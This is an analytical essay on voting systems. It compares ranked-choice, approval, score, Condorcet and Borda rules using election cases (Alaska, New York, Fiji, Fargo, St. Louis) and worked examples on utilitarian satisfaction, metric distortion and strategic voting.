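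Durning argues that ranked-choice voting helps moderates win, and lists four winners: Murkowski, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, Mayor Eric Adams of New York and Representative Jared Golden of Maine. Youngkin and Adams won their parties' nominations by ranked-choice voting. But Murkowski, Youngkin and Adams all led on first choices, so only Golden's victory depended on transfers. In 2018 he trailed the Republican Bruce Poliquin by 45.6 per cent to 46.3 on first choices and won the final round by 50.6 to 49.4. The other three might have campaigned differently or faced different opponents under plurality voting, but their victories alone don't show that ranking helped them.

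In New York's Democratic primary for mayor in June 2025, by contrast, Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, led the first count and beat the more moderate Andrew Cuomo by 56 per cent to 44 in the final round. He and another progressive, Brad Lander, had asked their supporters to rank both of them. Volić and colleagues rightly present this as successful coalition-building, but the coalition was on the left. Four years earlier, the same party's primary, under the same system, had chosen Adams, whom Durning calls the most moderate of the front-runners. The median voter among those who take part in a primary may be some way from the city's political middle.

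### Fiji: parties in an ethnically divided country

The longest academic dispute about ranked-choice voting and moderation concerns Fiji, where the main political divide is between indigenous Fijians and Fijians of Indian descent. The American political scientist Donald Horowitz had argued that ranked ballots could reduce ethnic conflict, because parties would need second choices from the other community and would moderate their demands to get them. Fiji adopted ranked-choice voting in its 1997 constitution, partly for this reason.

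A coalition led by the mainly Indo-Fijian Labour Party won the first election, in 1999, and Mahendra Chaudhry became the country's first Indo-Fijian prime minister. Armed nationalists overthrew his government a year later. The National Federation Party, which had made an alliance with the main indigenous Fijian party, won about a third of the Indo-Fijian vote but no seats.

Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman argued that the system had failed to favour moderates and had sometimes helped their more radical rivals. Some hardline indigenous parties directed their preferences to Labour to hurt a more moderate indigenous party, so transfers between the communities did not always signal moderation. Fraenkel and Grofman also argued on theoretical grounds that if each community has a moderate and a radical party, the moderates may be eliminated before they receive any transfers.

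Horowitz replied that their model left out much of how parties bargain over preferences, and that Fiji lacked the conditions his theory required. Forty-six of the 71 seats were reserved for voters of a single ethnic group, so candidates for those seats had no voters from the other community to win over. This is a fair reason not to treat Fiji as a decisive test. But it also limits where the system could be expected to work, because ethnic groups in many divided countries live in separate areas, so most districts would have few voters from the other side.

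Unlike American ballots, Fiji's also let voters tick a party and accept its ranking of all the candidates, and the great majority did. The transfers therefore mostly followed deals between party leaders, so they are poor evidence of which candidates voters themselves found acceptable.

### Approval voting in Fargo and St. Louis

Approval voting has a much shorter record. Fargo, North Dakota, first used it in June 2020 and St. Louis, Missouri, in March 2021. By late 2022 the two cities had together held three approval elections, with fewer than 100,000 ballots in total.

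Durning saw no moderating effect in these elections. Nearly all the winners were established incumbents or candidates who he thinks would have won anyway. David Piepkorn, a Fargo city commissioner whom Durning describes as far-right, won re-election easily. Durning campaigns for ranked-choice voting, and no published ballots can confirm his judgement about who would have won anyway. But if he is right that approval voting didn't change who won, these elections also don't support critics' fear that it elects mediocre candidates.

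Many voters marked only one name, and politicians encouraged this. Fargo's mayor, Tim Mahoney, expected every candidate in 2022 to tell supporters to vote for only one candidate, and one of his challengers said she would do so. According to Durning, only 10 to 40 per cent of voters in ranked-choice elections rank a single candidate.

In St. Louis, voters use approval voting in a primary to select two candidates, and a run-off between them decides the winner. The mayoral primaries had four candidates in both 2021 and 2025, and the same two reached the run-off each time.

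| Candidate | Approvals in 2021 (per cent) | Approvals in 2025 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Tishaura Jones | 57 | 33 |
| Cara Spencer | 46 | 68 |
| Lewis Reed | 39 | – |
| Michael Butler | – | 25 |
| Andrew Jones | 14 | 14 |

These percentages add up to 156 in 2021 and 140 in 2025, so voters marked an average of about 1.6 candidates in 2021 and 1.4 in 2025. At least 44 per cent of voters therefore marked only one candidate in 2021, and at least 60 per cent did in 2025. The candidate with the most approvals also won the run-off both times. Jones won narrowly in 2021, and Spencer won by 64 per cent to 36 in 2025.

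One of Durning's objections to approval voting in a primary that selects two candidates is that the same voters can approve both finalists, whereas under plurality voting each finalist has separate supporters. In 2021, for example, both finalists ran as progressives. Durning also cites evidence from David Kimball, of the University of Missouri, that voters in majority-white wards of St. Louis marked more candidates for mayor than voters in majority-Black wards. If groups differ in how many candidates they mark, a candidate's total partly depends on which group supports that candidate.

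Alaska's August 2022 ballots give a rough idea of how many voters must approve a second choice for a middle candidate to win under approval voting. If everyone had approved their first choice, and the same share of each candidate's supporters had also approved their second, Begich would have overtaken Peltola once about a quarter of all voters approved two candidates. He would have won comfortably at the 40 per cent estimated for Fargo's mayoral race and lost at the 10 per cent estimated for the St. Louis council primaries.

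Fargo will provide no more evidence for now, because North Dakota banned both approval and ranked-choice voting in April 2025, after the city had held three approval elections. In November 2024, Missouri voters passed a constitutional amendment that bans ranked-choice voting and limits people to one vote for each office, but it exempts the existing system in St. Louis.

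## Should the winner be the candidate who gives voters the most satisfaction in total?

One argument for electing the candidate who gives voters the most satisfaction in total comes from utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally.

This aim does not inherently favour moderates. The candidate with the highest total may be a compromise candidate or someone whom one camp adores.

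### Choosing without knowing which voter you will be

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave two well-known arguments for the utilitarian aim. In the first, an impartial person imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society when comparing outcomes. Harsanyi argued that a rational person would then choose the outcome with the highest expected satisfaction. Since the chances are equal, that outcome also has the highest average satisfaction and, for a fixed number of people, the highest total.

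Suppose the voters in the 100-voter example again rate their first choice 10, their second 3 and their last 0. If Centre wins, the impartial chooser has a 25 per cent chance of a 10 and a 75 per cent chance of a 3, an average of 4.75. The average is 4.24 if Left wins and 4.01 if Right wins, so the chooser picks Centre.

On Harsanyi's approach, such ratings describe the risks people would accept. A supporter of Left who rates Centre at 3 would rather have Centre for certain than a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of Left and an 80 per cent chance of Right, but would take the gamble if the chance of Left were 40 per cent.

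Harsanyi's second argument is a theorem. It assumes that individuals and society all rank risky options by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Society's ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Giving everyone the same weight requires a further assumption of impartiality.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utilities of this kind represent choices between gambles and needn't measure satisfaction. A cautious voter and a bold one might get equal satisfaction from Centre but rate it differently. Defenders can reply that the risks people take are good evidence of how much an outcome matters to them, though this is a weaker claim than saying that those risks measure satisfaction.

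### How much must voters like their second choice?

The total-satisfaction winner changes if Left's and Right's supporters like Centre slightly less. The table keeps all the other ratings the same.

| Rating of Centre by Left's and Right's supporters | Left's total | Centre's total | Right's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 424 | 475 | 401 |
| 2 | 424 | 400 | 401 |

At a rating of 2, Left has the highest total and Centre the lowest, although Centre still wins every two-way vote. Centre overtakes Left at a rating of about 2.3.

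A majority can prefer one candidate while another gives voters more satisfaction in total, because the total also depends on how strongly voters prefer each candidate. In the two-way vote between Centre and Left, at a rating of 2, 60 voters prefer Centre by an average of 4.9 points and 40 prefer Left by an average of 8, so Left has the higher total. With a 60–40 split, the minority's candidate has the higher total whenever the minority's average preference is more than one and a half times as strong as the majority's.

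If the two sides in a two-way vote feel equally strongly on average, the majority's choice also gives voters more satisfaction in total. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) discusses the social choice theorist Marcus Pivato's work on broader conditions under which this is true. But the vote can't show whether such conditions hold, because it records which option each voter prefers but not how strongly.

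### How fast does dissatisfaction grow?

When voters judge candidates by position, the case for a compromise candidate depends on how voters' dissatisfaction grows with their distance from the winner. Suppose 51 voters are at 0 on a line and 49 are at 10, with one candidate at 0 and another at 5.

| Measure of dissatisfaction | Total if the winner is at 0 | Total if the winner is at 5 |
|---|---|---|
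| Distance | 490 | 500 |
| Squared distance | 4,900 | 2,500 |

If dissatisfaction is proportional to distance, the candidate at 0 is slightly better, because moving the winner from 0 to 5 adds five units of dissatisfaction for each of the 51 voters and removes five for each of the 49. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance, the candidate at 5 is better, because the same move adds 25 units for each of the 51 voters but removes 75 for each of the 49.

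In general, the median voter's position minimises the total distance between the winner and the voters. From any other position, a small step towards the median brings the winner closer to more voters than it moves the winner away from, and each voter's distance changes by the same amount.

The mean, or average, position minimises total squared distance. When distances are squared, a small step matters to each voter in proportion to how far away they are. The best position is therefore the mean, where the distances to voters on each side add up to the same total. In this example the mean is 4.9, so the candidate at 5 is almost ideal.

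The candidate at 5 isn't moderate in the sense of being close to the median voter, who is at 0. A Condorcet method would elect the candidate at 0 under either assumption, by 51 votes to 49. Approval voting would elect the candidate at 5 if everyone found a distance of 5 acceptable but 10 too far.

The compromise would still win if dissatisfaction grew with distance to the power of 1.03 rather than the square, because the two groups are almost equal in size. But dissatisfaction might level off, as it would for voters who regard anyone outside their own camp as nearly as bad as the worst candidate. If it grows with the square root of distance, the compromise at 5 does much worse, with total dissatisfaction of about 224, against about 155 for the candidate at 0.

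### How do voting systems score on average?

Researchers usually test voting systems against this aim by simulating electorates in which they know how satisfied each voter would be with each candidate. Merrill scored seven systems this way, using a measure called social-utility efficiency. A system scores 100 per cent if it always elects the candidate who gives voters the most total satisfaction, and 0 if its winners are on average no better than candidates chosen at random. Supporters of approval and score voting often cite a similar measure, voter satisfaction efficiency, which can also account for polls and tactical voting.

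A related measure, Bayesian regret, is the average satisfaction lost by not electing the best candidate. When Centre is rated 3 in the 100-voter example, plurality voting elects Left and loses 51 points, while ranked-choice voting elects Right and loses 74. When Centre is rated 2, plurality voting loses nothing, ranked-choice voting loses 23 points and a Condorcet method loses 24.

The efficiency scores can be calculated from probability theory for one simple case, with three candidates and a very large number of honest voters. Each voter's rating of each candidate is drawn independently, with every value from 0 to 10 equally likely.

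| System | Social-utility efficiency (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Plurality voting | 75 |
| Ranked-choice voting | 81 |
| Borda count | 87 |
| Approval voting, marking every candidate above the voter's own average | 87.5 |

Approval voting narrowly beats the Borda count because it shows whether a voter's second choice is closer to the first or the last. With ten candidates, plurality falls to 50 per cent, while the Borda count rises to 95 per cent. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer note in *On the Justice of Decision Rules* (2011) that Weber showed in 1978 that the Borda count is the best scoring rule in large electorates of this kind.

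These percentages make the differences look larger than they are. When a million voters rate candidates at random, all the candidates have almost the same average rating, so total satisfaction is almost the same whoever wins. The model also has no political camps, so we can learn little from it about polarising candidates.

More realistic simulations give conflicting results on how much the choice of system matters. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) tested 54 rules on electorates drawn from two surveys and four theoretical models, and found that most had very similar efficiency scores. By contrast, *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* (Zhang, Killewald and colleagues, 2025) reports a large gap between Condorcet methods and other rules. Plurality and ranked-choice voting came last on all the measures in that paper.

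The teams' results may differ partly because they measured different things and generated voters differently. Condorcet methods do well in models where satisfaction falls steadily with distance along a line, because those models favour candidates near the median. They can do badly when each camp cares intensely about its own candidate and little about the others. McCune and colleagues mention that Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit returned to Merrill's question in 2024.

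### How badly can a system do?

Computer scientists have also studied how badly a voting rule can do in the worst case. They assume that voters rank candidates by how far away they are on any number of issues, and that dissatisfaction is proportional to distance. The best candidate is the one with the smallest total distance from the voters. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the winner's total distance to the best candidate's. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always elects the best candidate.

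No rule that uses only rankings and no randomness can guarantee a distortion below 3. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) shows why with two candidates and two voters. In a version with 100 voters, candidates A and B stand at 0 and 10, and 50 voters prefer each. A's supporters might all be at 5, halfway between the candidates, and B's at 10. The voters' total distance is then 750 from A and 250 from B. If A's supporters are instead at 0 and B's at 5, the totals are reversed. The ballots are identical in both cases, so whichever candidate a rule elects could have three times the total distance of the other.

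An ordinary majority can come close to this limit. If 51 voters are at 5 and narrowly prefer A, while 49 are at 10, A wins even though its total distance from the voters is 745 and B's is only 255.

Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, found a rule that always achieves 3. Their rule, Plurality Matching, assigns each voter a partner, using every voter as a partner exactly once. It elects a candidate W for whom this can be done so that every voter likes W at least as much as their partner's favourite. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved that such a candidate always exists. The guarantee then takes four steps:

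1. Take any voter and their partner, and let B be the best candidate. The voter is at least as close to W as to the partner's favourite.
2. The distance from the voter to the partner's favourite is no more than the length of a detour that goes first to B, then to the partner, and then to the partner's favourite.
3. The partner is at least as close to their own favourite as to B. The detour is therefore no longer than the voter's distance from B plus twice the partner's distance from B.
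4. Adding this up over all the pairs counts each voter once as a voter and once as a partner. W's total distance is therefore at most three times B's.

In the 100-voter example, only Centre meets the condition. Voters who rank a candidate last can be paired only with voters who rank that candidate first, so a candidate with more last places than first places cannot qualify. Left has 52 last places and 40 first places, and Right has 48 and 35.

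Common voting systems have weaker guarantees. The next table is based on *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021). The Copeland rule, a Condorcet method, elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests.

| Rule | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Plurality voting and the Borda count | 5 with three candidates, 19 with ten |
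| Approval voting | 199 with 100 voters, and higher with more |
| Ranked-choice voting | At most 15 on a line; can grow slowly with the number of candidates when there are many issues |
| Copeland rule | 5 |
| Plurality Matching | 3 |

Vote splitting produces the figure for plurality. Suppose one candidate stands at 0 and two stand at 10. If 34 voters at 5 choose the first candidate and 66 voters at 10 divide equally between the other two, the first wins with 34 votes to 33 each. The voters' total distance from the winner is 830, about 4.9 times the 170 for either rival.

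The figure for approval voting comes from voters who approve too many candidates. Suppose two candidates stand at 0 and 10. Ninety-nine voters at 10 approve both, and one voter at 5 approves only the candidate at 0, who wins by 100 to 99. The voters' total distance from the winner is 995, compared with 5 from the loser. Such an election is very unlikely, but it shows how an approval ballot can hide a strong preference between two acceptable candidates.

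Choosing the winner partly by lot can improve the guarantee. In the tie between A and B, tossing a coin gives an expected total of 500, twice the best possible. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, report that the best known lottery guarantees an expected total of at most 2.1248 times the best possible, and that no lottery can guarantee less than 2.1126 times. They add that such lotteries may include candidates whom most voters find unacceptable, and are hard to explain and audit.

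### When the worst case is a compromise nobody wants

The ranking of voting systems changes if voters' ratings of candidates needn't reflect their distance from them. Suppose each voter divides one point among the candidates according to how much they like them. With four candidates, the plurality winner is the favourite of at least a quarter of voters, and each of those voters gives the winner at least a quarter of a point. The winner therefore gets at least a sixteenth of all the points.

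The Borda count and Condorcet methods offer no such minimum. If three equal camps each have their own favourite and all rank a fourth candidate second, the fourth candidate wins under both. Yet each voter might give almost all of their one point of satisfaction to their favourite and almost none to the fourth candidate. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) reports that plurality has the best worst-case guarantee, while the Borda count and the Copeland rule, a Condorcet method, have none.

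The result reverses again if voters sometimes rank candidates in the wrong order, especially candidates they like about equally. People who see almost no difference between the compromise and the candidates below it would often swap them, so a nearly worthless compromise would lose many of its second places. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) also finds that the Borda count does much better under this assumption when dissatisfaction is measured by distance.

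Worst cases usually require voters and candidates to be in very particular positions. In *Of the People*, Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe (2017) showed that when a majority vote decides between two candidates drawn at random from the electorate, the worst possible expected ratio falls from 3 to between 1.5 and 2. Distortion is therefore more useful for finding out what could go wrong than for predicting how satisfied voters will be.

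### Should the worst-off voter count for more?

Harsanyi's impartial chooser cares about the average and accepts some risk of a very bad result. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but argued that people choosing the basic rules of society would first protect the worst-off. Harsanyi replied that this is far too cautious, because it would reject a large benefit for almost everyone to spare one person a tiny loss.

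Rawls was writing about social institutions, not individual elections, but the principle of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, called maximin, can be applied to candidates. In the 100-voter example, Centre wins under maximin even if Left's and Right's supporters rate Centre at only 2, because nobody is then below 2, whereas a victory for Left or Right leaves many voters at 0. In a large electorate, however, each candidate will probably get a 0 from at least one voter, and they would then all tie.

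A less extreme approach gives extra weight to improvements for dissatisfied voters. One way is to add the square roots of the ratings, so that moving one voter from 0 to 1 counts as much as moving another from 1 to 4. Centre then needs a rating of about 0.7 from the other camps to overtake Left, instead of 2.3.

This is a moral judgement about whose satisfaction matters more. It resembles the claim that dissatisfaction grows faster with distance but needs different support, because that claim is about how voters feel, and surveys or experiments could count against it.

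Apesteguia and colleagues worked out which rule best serves each aim when ballots show only rankings. They assume that ratings are independent and come from the same distribution for all voters and candidates. To get the highest total on average, each place in the ranking should earn points equal to the average rating of candidates in that place. If there are three candidates and ratings are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, a voter's first choice averages 7.5, the second 5 and the third 2.5. Because the gaps between these averages are equal, this rule picks the same winner as the Borda count, which gives 2, 1 and 0 points.

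They also considered the opposite of maximin, called maximax, which makes the best-off voter as satisfied as possible. If first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, their formulas give the following values for second place, the last two of which are approximate.

| Aim | Value of a second place |
|---|---|
| Highest total satisfaction | 1/2 |
| Best result for the worst-off voter | 3/4 |
| Best result for the best-off voter | 1/4 |

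The best rule moves closer to voting against one candidate when the aim is to protect the worst-off voters, and closer to plurality voting when the aim is to please the best-off, known as maximax. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that maximax may therefore influence democratic institutions more than one would expect of such a strange ideal.

Even if the goal is the highest total satisfaction, the best voting rule depends on how voters rate the candidates. If high ratings are more common than low ones, the largest differences are among a voter's lowest-ranked candidates, so second place should be worth more than half as much as first place. If low ratings are more common, it should be worth less than half. Second place should be worth about 0.57 of a first place when the frequency of ratings rises steadily from the bottom of the scale to the top, and about 0.43 when it falls steadily.

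In the 100-voter example, Centre wins if a second place is worth more than about 0.22, so it wins under every value mentioned here. But these values assume that one voter's ratings don't predict another's. In an electorate of hostile camps that all nearly despise Centre, the right value could be below 0.22, and Left would win.

The aims also conflicted in Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier's laboratory elections. Approval voting often selected the option with the larger total payment, while the Borda count often selected the one with equal payments.

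### Can one person's satisfaction be compared with another's?

Adding up satisfaction requires a common unit. A voter who feels mildly about every election and one who feels passionately may both give their favourite 10 and their least favourite 0, so scores don't guarantee such a unit. Rankings don't provide one either, as Shah notes, because they stay the same if all of one voter's utilities are multiplied by a hundred.

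*Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) gives an example with two options. Supporters of the first get a utility of 1 from it and 0 from the second, while supporters of the second get 100 from it and 0 from the first. If the two groups are about equal in size, the second option gives about 100 times as much total utility, but voters can't express this difference on ranked ballots. They can't express it with ratings from 0 to 10 either, because both groups have to use the same scale.

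A common reply is to equalise voters' scales deliberately, as *Utilitarian Social Choice and Voting* (2026) does, and as a score ballot does with a fixed top and bottom. This gives every voter the same maximum influence, which is an attractive principle for an election. But the total then measures satisfaction relative to each voter's own range, so Harsanyi's argument no longer fully supports maximising it.

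There is also more than one way to put voters' ratings on a common scale. In the 100-voter example, suppose Left's and Right's supporters rate Centre at 2.4. If every voter's ratings run from 0 to 10, Centre wins by 430 points to 424. If each voter's ratings are rescaled to add up to 1, Left wins by 34.1 to 33.7. Neither method is obviously fairer.

Models based on distance avoid rescaling only by assuming that equal distances bother everyone equally. That assumption seems a reasonable simplification for studying voting systems, but it doesn't show that people's feelings are comparable.

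Some comparisons require only that people understand words in the same way. De Swart's *How to Choose a President, Mayor, Chair* uses an example from Balinski and Laraki with five voters and two candidates.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | acceptable | poor | excellent | very good |
| B | very good | good | acceptable | poor | reject |

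B wins a two-way vote by three to two. But A's best grade is better than B's best, A's second-best is better than B's second-best, and so on down to the worst. Anyone who thinks that only the grades matter, and not which voter gave them, should prefer A, whatever numbers the grades stand for. In many pairs of candidates, though, neither leads at every rank, and the choice then depends on those numbers.

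Another approach tries to infer strength of feeling from rankings. Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Kenneth Arrow's independence condition is too strict. Arrow's condition requires society's choice between two candidates to depend only on how voters order those two, which rules out any use of intensity. Maskin's weaker condition also allows the choice to depend on how many other candidates voters rank between them. Only the Borda count satisfies this condition along with several standard requirements.

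The number of candidates a voter ranks between two others is a crude guide to how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Nitzan and Nitzan note in *Balancing Democracy* that scoring rules of this kind assign the same arbitrary utilities to everyone who gives the same ranking. A new candidate can also make a preference look stronger or weaker even though no voter's feelings have changed.

Voters may reduce the problem if they care about one another. In the example with utilities of 1 and 100, a supporter of the first option would switch if they gave only 2 per cent of the weight to everyone's average satisfaction and the rest to their own. But they would have to know how much was at stake for the other side.

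### Exaggerating on the ballot

Score voting elects the total-satisfaction winner if people rate the candidates honestly, but they can often get a result they prefer by exaggerating. In the case where Centre is rated at 3 and leads Left by 475 to 424, if Left's supporters cut their rating of Centre to 0, Centre's total falls to 355 and Left wins.

The other camp can exaggerate too. Suppose Centre is rated at 2, so that honest scoring elects Left. Right's supporters prefer Centre to Left and can raise their score for Centre to 10. Even if Left's supporters then cut theirs to 0, Centre gets 600 points and wins easily. Every score for Centre is now either 0 or 10, as under approval voting, and the Condorcet winner beats the candidate with the highest honest total.

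Majority judgment offers some protection against this. If a candidate's three grades are "good", "acceptable" and "poor", the median stays at "acceptable" even if the voter who gave "good" raises it to "excellent". De Swart stresses that adding up points offers no such protection. But the median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far the other grades are from the middle, which a utilitarian wants to count.

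Quadratic voting instead charges people for their votes. One vote costs one unit, two cost four and three cost nine, so each extra vote costs more than the last. Voters keep buying until another vote isn't worth its price, which makes the number of votes they buy roughly proportional to the strength of their preference. But if votes are bought with money, rich voters can buy more of them for the same strength of preference. Giving everyone an equal budget of credits avoids this, but works only if people have several decisions to spend them on.

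A utilitarian might instead choose a system that is hard to manipulate, if it gives voters nearly as much satisfaction. Green-Armytage and colleagues found that ranked-choice voting and a hybrid of it with a Condorcet method resisted tactical voting best among all the rules that aren't dictatorships. Most of their rules had similar efficiency scores, so the utilitarian case for ranked-choice voting is stronger than its results with honest ballots alone would suggest. The case is weaker in elections with a centre squeeze, where ranked-choice voting can elect someone who gives voters much less satisfaction than another candidate would.

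### Should people with strong feelings have more power?

Choosing the candidate with the highest total satisfaction lets a passionate minority defeat a majority with a mild preference. Utilitarians see this as an advantage because it can protect people who have a lot to lose from a decision that barely affects everyone else. Critics think it rewards fanaticism, and many also think a majority has a claim to its choice however mild its preference.

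A fixed scale limits the minority's power. If voters rate two candidates from 0 to 10, a minority of 10 per cent can prevail only if the majority prefers its candidate by no more than about 1.1 points on average. A minority of 40 per cent, like Left's supporters, can overcome an average preference of up to 6.7 points.

Ratings don't show why voters feel strongly. A voter may rate a candidate at 0 because the candidate would take away their health care, or because the candidate belongs to an ethnic group the voter hates. Harsanyi thought that preferences based on malice, envy or resentment should not count towards the total. Excluding them would answer the moral objection, but officials can't tell from a ballot which ratings to leave out. Parties might also gain from making their supporters angrier, since voters who come to despise a rival lower the rival's total even if they like their own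 candidate no better than before.

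## Should strong support count for more than broad acceptance?

Requiring that many voters rank the winner first is a simpler way to give weight to strong feelings than adding up ratings. Defenders of ranked-choice voting call this core support. FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting in the United States, argues in *Alternatives to RCV* that "a winner should be at least one voter's first choice". It objects that Condorcet methods encourage candidates to seem the "least offensive" instead of taking strong positions, and concludes that "there are times when the Condorcet winner should not win".

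The argument for giving strong support more weight is that elected officials have to make unpopular decisions and need people who will defend them. A candidate whom everyone tolerates but few people wanted may have no such supporters, and so no mandate. FairVote states the link between first choices and effective leadership as a belief, and gives no evidence from people who have held office.

One first-choice vote is a very low minimum. Nick Begich, the Condorcet winner who lost in Alaska in August 2022, had 53,810 first-choice votes. The argument about leadership requires a much higher minimum, and FairVote doesn't name one. Ranked-choice voting has no fixed minimum either, since a candidate only has to avoid last place in every round.

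Ross Hyman and three advocates of ranked-choice voting define core support more exactly in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*. To compare two candidates, they take the round in which the first of the two is eliminated and leave out every voter who prefers a third candidate still in the race. In the 100-voter example, Centre is eliminated first. Leaving out Right's 35 supporters, Left leads Centre by 40 to 25. Leaving out Left's 40, Right leads Centre by 35 to 25. All 100 voters count in the comparison between Right and Left because Centre is already out. Right wins that by 52 to 48, so it beats both rivals on core support.

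Hyman and his co-authors appeal to freedom of association to defend leaving some voters out of a choice between two candidates. Party members choose their nominee without the other party's help, so Alaska's Republicans might fairly choose between Begich and Sarah Palin without Mary Peltola's supporters. Similarly, Donald Trump's opponents might choose between Begich and Peltola without his supporters.

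This definition fits a primary better than a general election, whose winner represents everybody. Either Begich or Peltola would represent Palin's supporters, but the definition doesn't count those voters' preference between the two. The paper also proves that ranked-choice voting is the only method that meets its criterion, so the criterion describes ranked-choice voting well but is hardly an independent reason to adopt it.

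### When a majority's favourite loses

The majority criterion requires that a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first wins. Plurality voting, ranked-choice voting and all Condorcet methods satisfy it, but approval and score voting can break it. In an example from LibreTexts' *What's Wrong with Approval Voting*, A is the first choice of 80 voters out of 100. If every voter approves their top two candidates, B wins with 100 approvals to A's 80.

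FairVote has a harsher example for score voting, in which 100 voters score two candidates from 0 to 99. Ninety-eight of them greatly dislike B and don't think much of A either, so they give A one point and B none. The other two give B 99 points and A none, and B wins by 198 to 98.

Both results depend on how the majority fills in its ballots. Under approval voting, a majority that marks only its favourite can't lose, because no other candidate can reach half the vote. In the score example, the 98 voters used only about a hundredth of the scale to oppose someone they greatly disliked. If they had given A the full 99 points, A would have won by 9,702 to 198. A defender of score voting can say that the majority is to blame for its own loss. But the system gave the two voters who understood it a great deal of power over the 98 who didn't, which is a fair criticism of using it in public elections.

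The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, replies that the system will nearly always elect the Condorcet winner even when people vote tactically. A majority's favourite is always the Condorcet winner, so such a candidate should rarely lose if voters follow the polls. If the polls in the LibreTexts example show A first and B second, A's 80 supporters mark only A under the leader rule described earlier, and A wins by 80 to 20.

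A broader version of the criterion covers majorities split between several candidates. If more than half the voters prefer every member of some group of candidates to everyone outside it, a member of the group must win. Ranked-choice voting always meets this standard, which FairVote's *Comparing single-winner voting methods* counts as an advantage.

In the 100-voter example, 52 voters prefer both Right and Centre to Left, so the broader criterion rules out Left. Plurality voting violates it by electing Left, while ranked-choice voting, which elects Right, and a Condorcet method, which elects Centre, both satisfy it. The criterion is therefore a reason to reject Left, but not a reason to prefer Right's core support to Centre's wider appeal.

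### Why protecting a favourite can hurt a compromise

Advocates of ranked-choice voting put great weight on later-no-harm, the property that supporting a second choice can never make a voter's first choice lose. Ranked-choice voting has this property because officials look at a voter's second choice only after the first has been eliminated. FairVote has called systems that plainly lack it "illusions for reformers of governmental elections", arguing that voters in a serious contest will protect their favourite by naming nobody else.

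Approval voting lacks it, as Sightline also points out. In the 100-voter example, Left would win if everyone marked only a favourite, but would lose to Centre if 16 of Left's supporters honestly marked Centre as well.

A compromise candidate usually wins with the help of voters who prefer somebody else. When their favourite is still a serious contender, a system can elect the compromise only by using their second choices against that favourite, which later-no-harm forbids. This rule lets Left's supporters rank Centre second without hurting Left, but it also prevents those rankings from helping Centre while Left is still in contention.

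No Condorcet method can have this property, as an example with nine voters shows.

1. One voter ranks A, B, C in that order, another ranks B, C, A, and a third ranks C, A, B. Two more voters rank only A, two rank only B and two rank only C.
2. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4 to 3. There is no Condorcet winner, so the method has to choose somebody by another rule. Suppose it chooses A.
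3. The two voters who ranked only A now add C as their second choice. C beats B by 5 to 4 and still beats A by 4 to 3, so the method must elect C.
4. A has lost because A's own supporters named a second choice. The ballots treat all three candidates alike, so the same thing can happen if the method first chooses B or C.

Under Condorcet methods, this harm can occur only when there is a cycle, because if a voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner, adding names below the favourite doesn't change any of the favourite's two-way contests. Real elections without a Condorcet winner are rare, so the objection is much weaker against Condorcet methods than against approval voting, where approving a second candidate can make the favourite lose any close race. The many voters in Fargo and St. Louis who marked only one candidate may have been protecting a favourite, though some may have liked nobody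 else.

Later-no-harm also does not remove the risk of ranking a favourite first. In Alaska, Palin's supporters did not hurt her chances by ranking Begich second, but by ranking her above him they helped to elect Peltola.

### Can approval voting elect a mediocre candidate?

The best-known academic dispute over approval voting began with a different complaint. In *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) describe 15 voters.

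| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | C | B |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | A |

If everyone marks only a favourite, A wins. If two of C's supporters also mark B, B wins with seven approvals. If instead three supporters of the other candidates also mark C, C wins with seven. Every voter is honest in all three cases. The two mathematicians proved that such examples exist with three or more candidates, and that the same voters' rankings can produce every possible order of finish. They concluded that approval voting was in some ways worse than plurality.

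C is the Condorcet winner despite having only four first choices, and Saari and Van Newenhizen treat C as the candidate the group really prefers. Ranked-choice voting would eliminate C and elect B. So their objection to approval voting is almost the reverse of FairVote's. They fear it will fail to elect the compromise candidate, or elect that candidate only by accident.

Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, replied that this indeterminacy is a virtue, because two electorates with the same rankings may differ in how much they like C, and approval ballots can reflect the difference. They added that data from a recent election showed that the Borda count, which Saari favours, is highly vulnerable to strategic voters. Saari and Newenhizen (1988), in *Is approval voting an ‘unmitigated evil’?*, answered that their opponents had weighed none of the costs.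 By their analysis, most sets of rankings leave the approval result open, and a small maverick group could decide it.

Who is right depends on why voters mark a second candidate. C may gain approvals because more people find C acceptable or because the ballot says "accept" instead of "support", and only in the first case has the result responded to opinion. The French experiments with grading scales suggest that both reasons contribute to real approvals.

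Another example credited to Saari does concern mediocrity. In a town of 10,000 people, 9,999 think A would be an excellent mayor, B a mediocre but passable one and C a disaster. The remaining voter thinks C excellent, B passable and A a disaster. If everyone approves of their top two, B wins with 10,000 approvals to A's 9,999.

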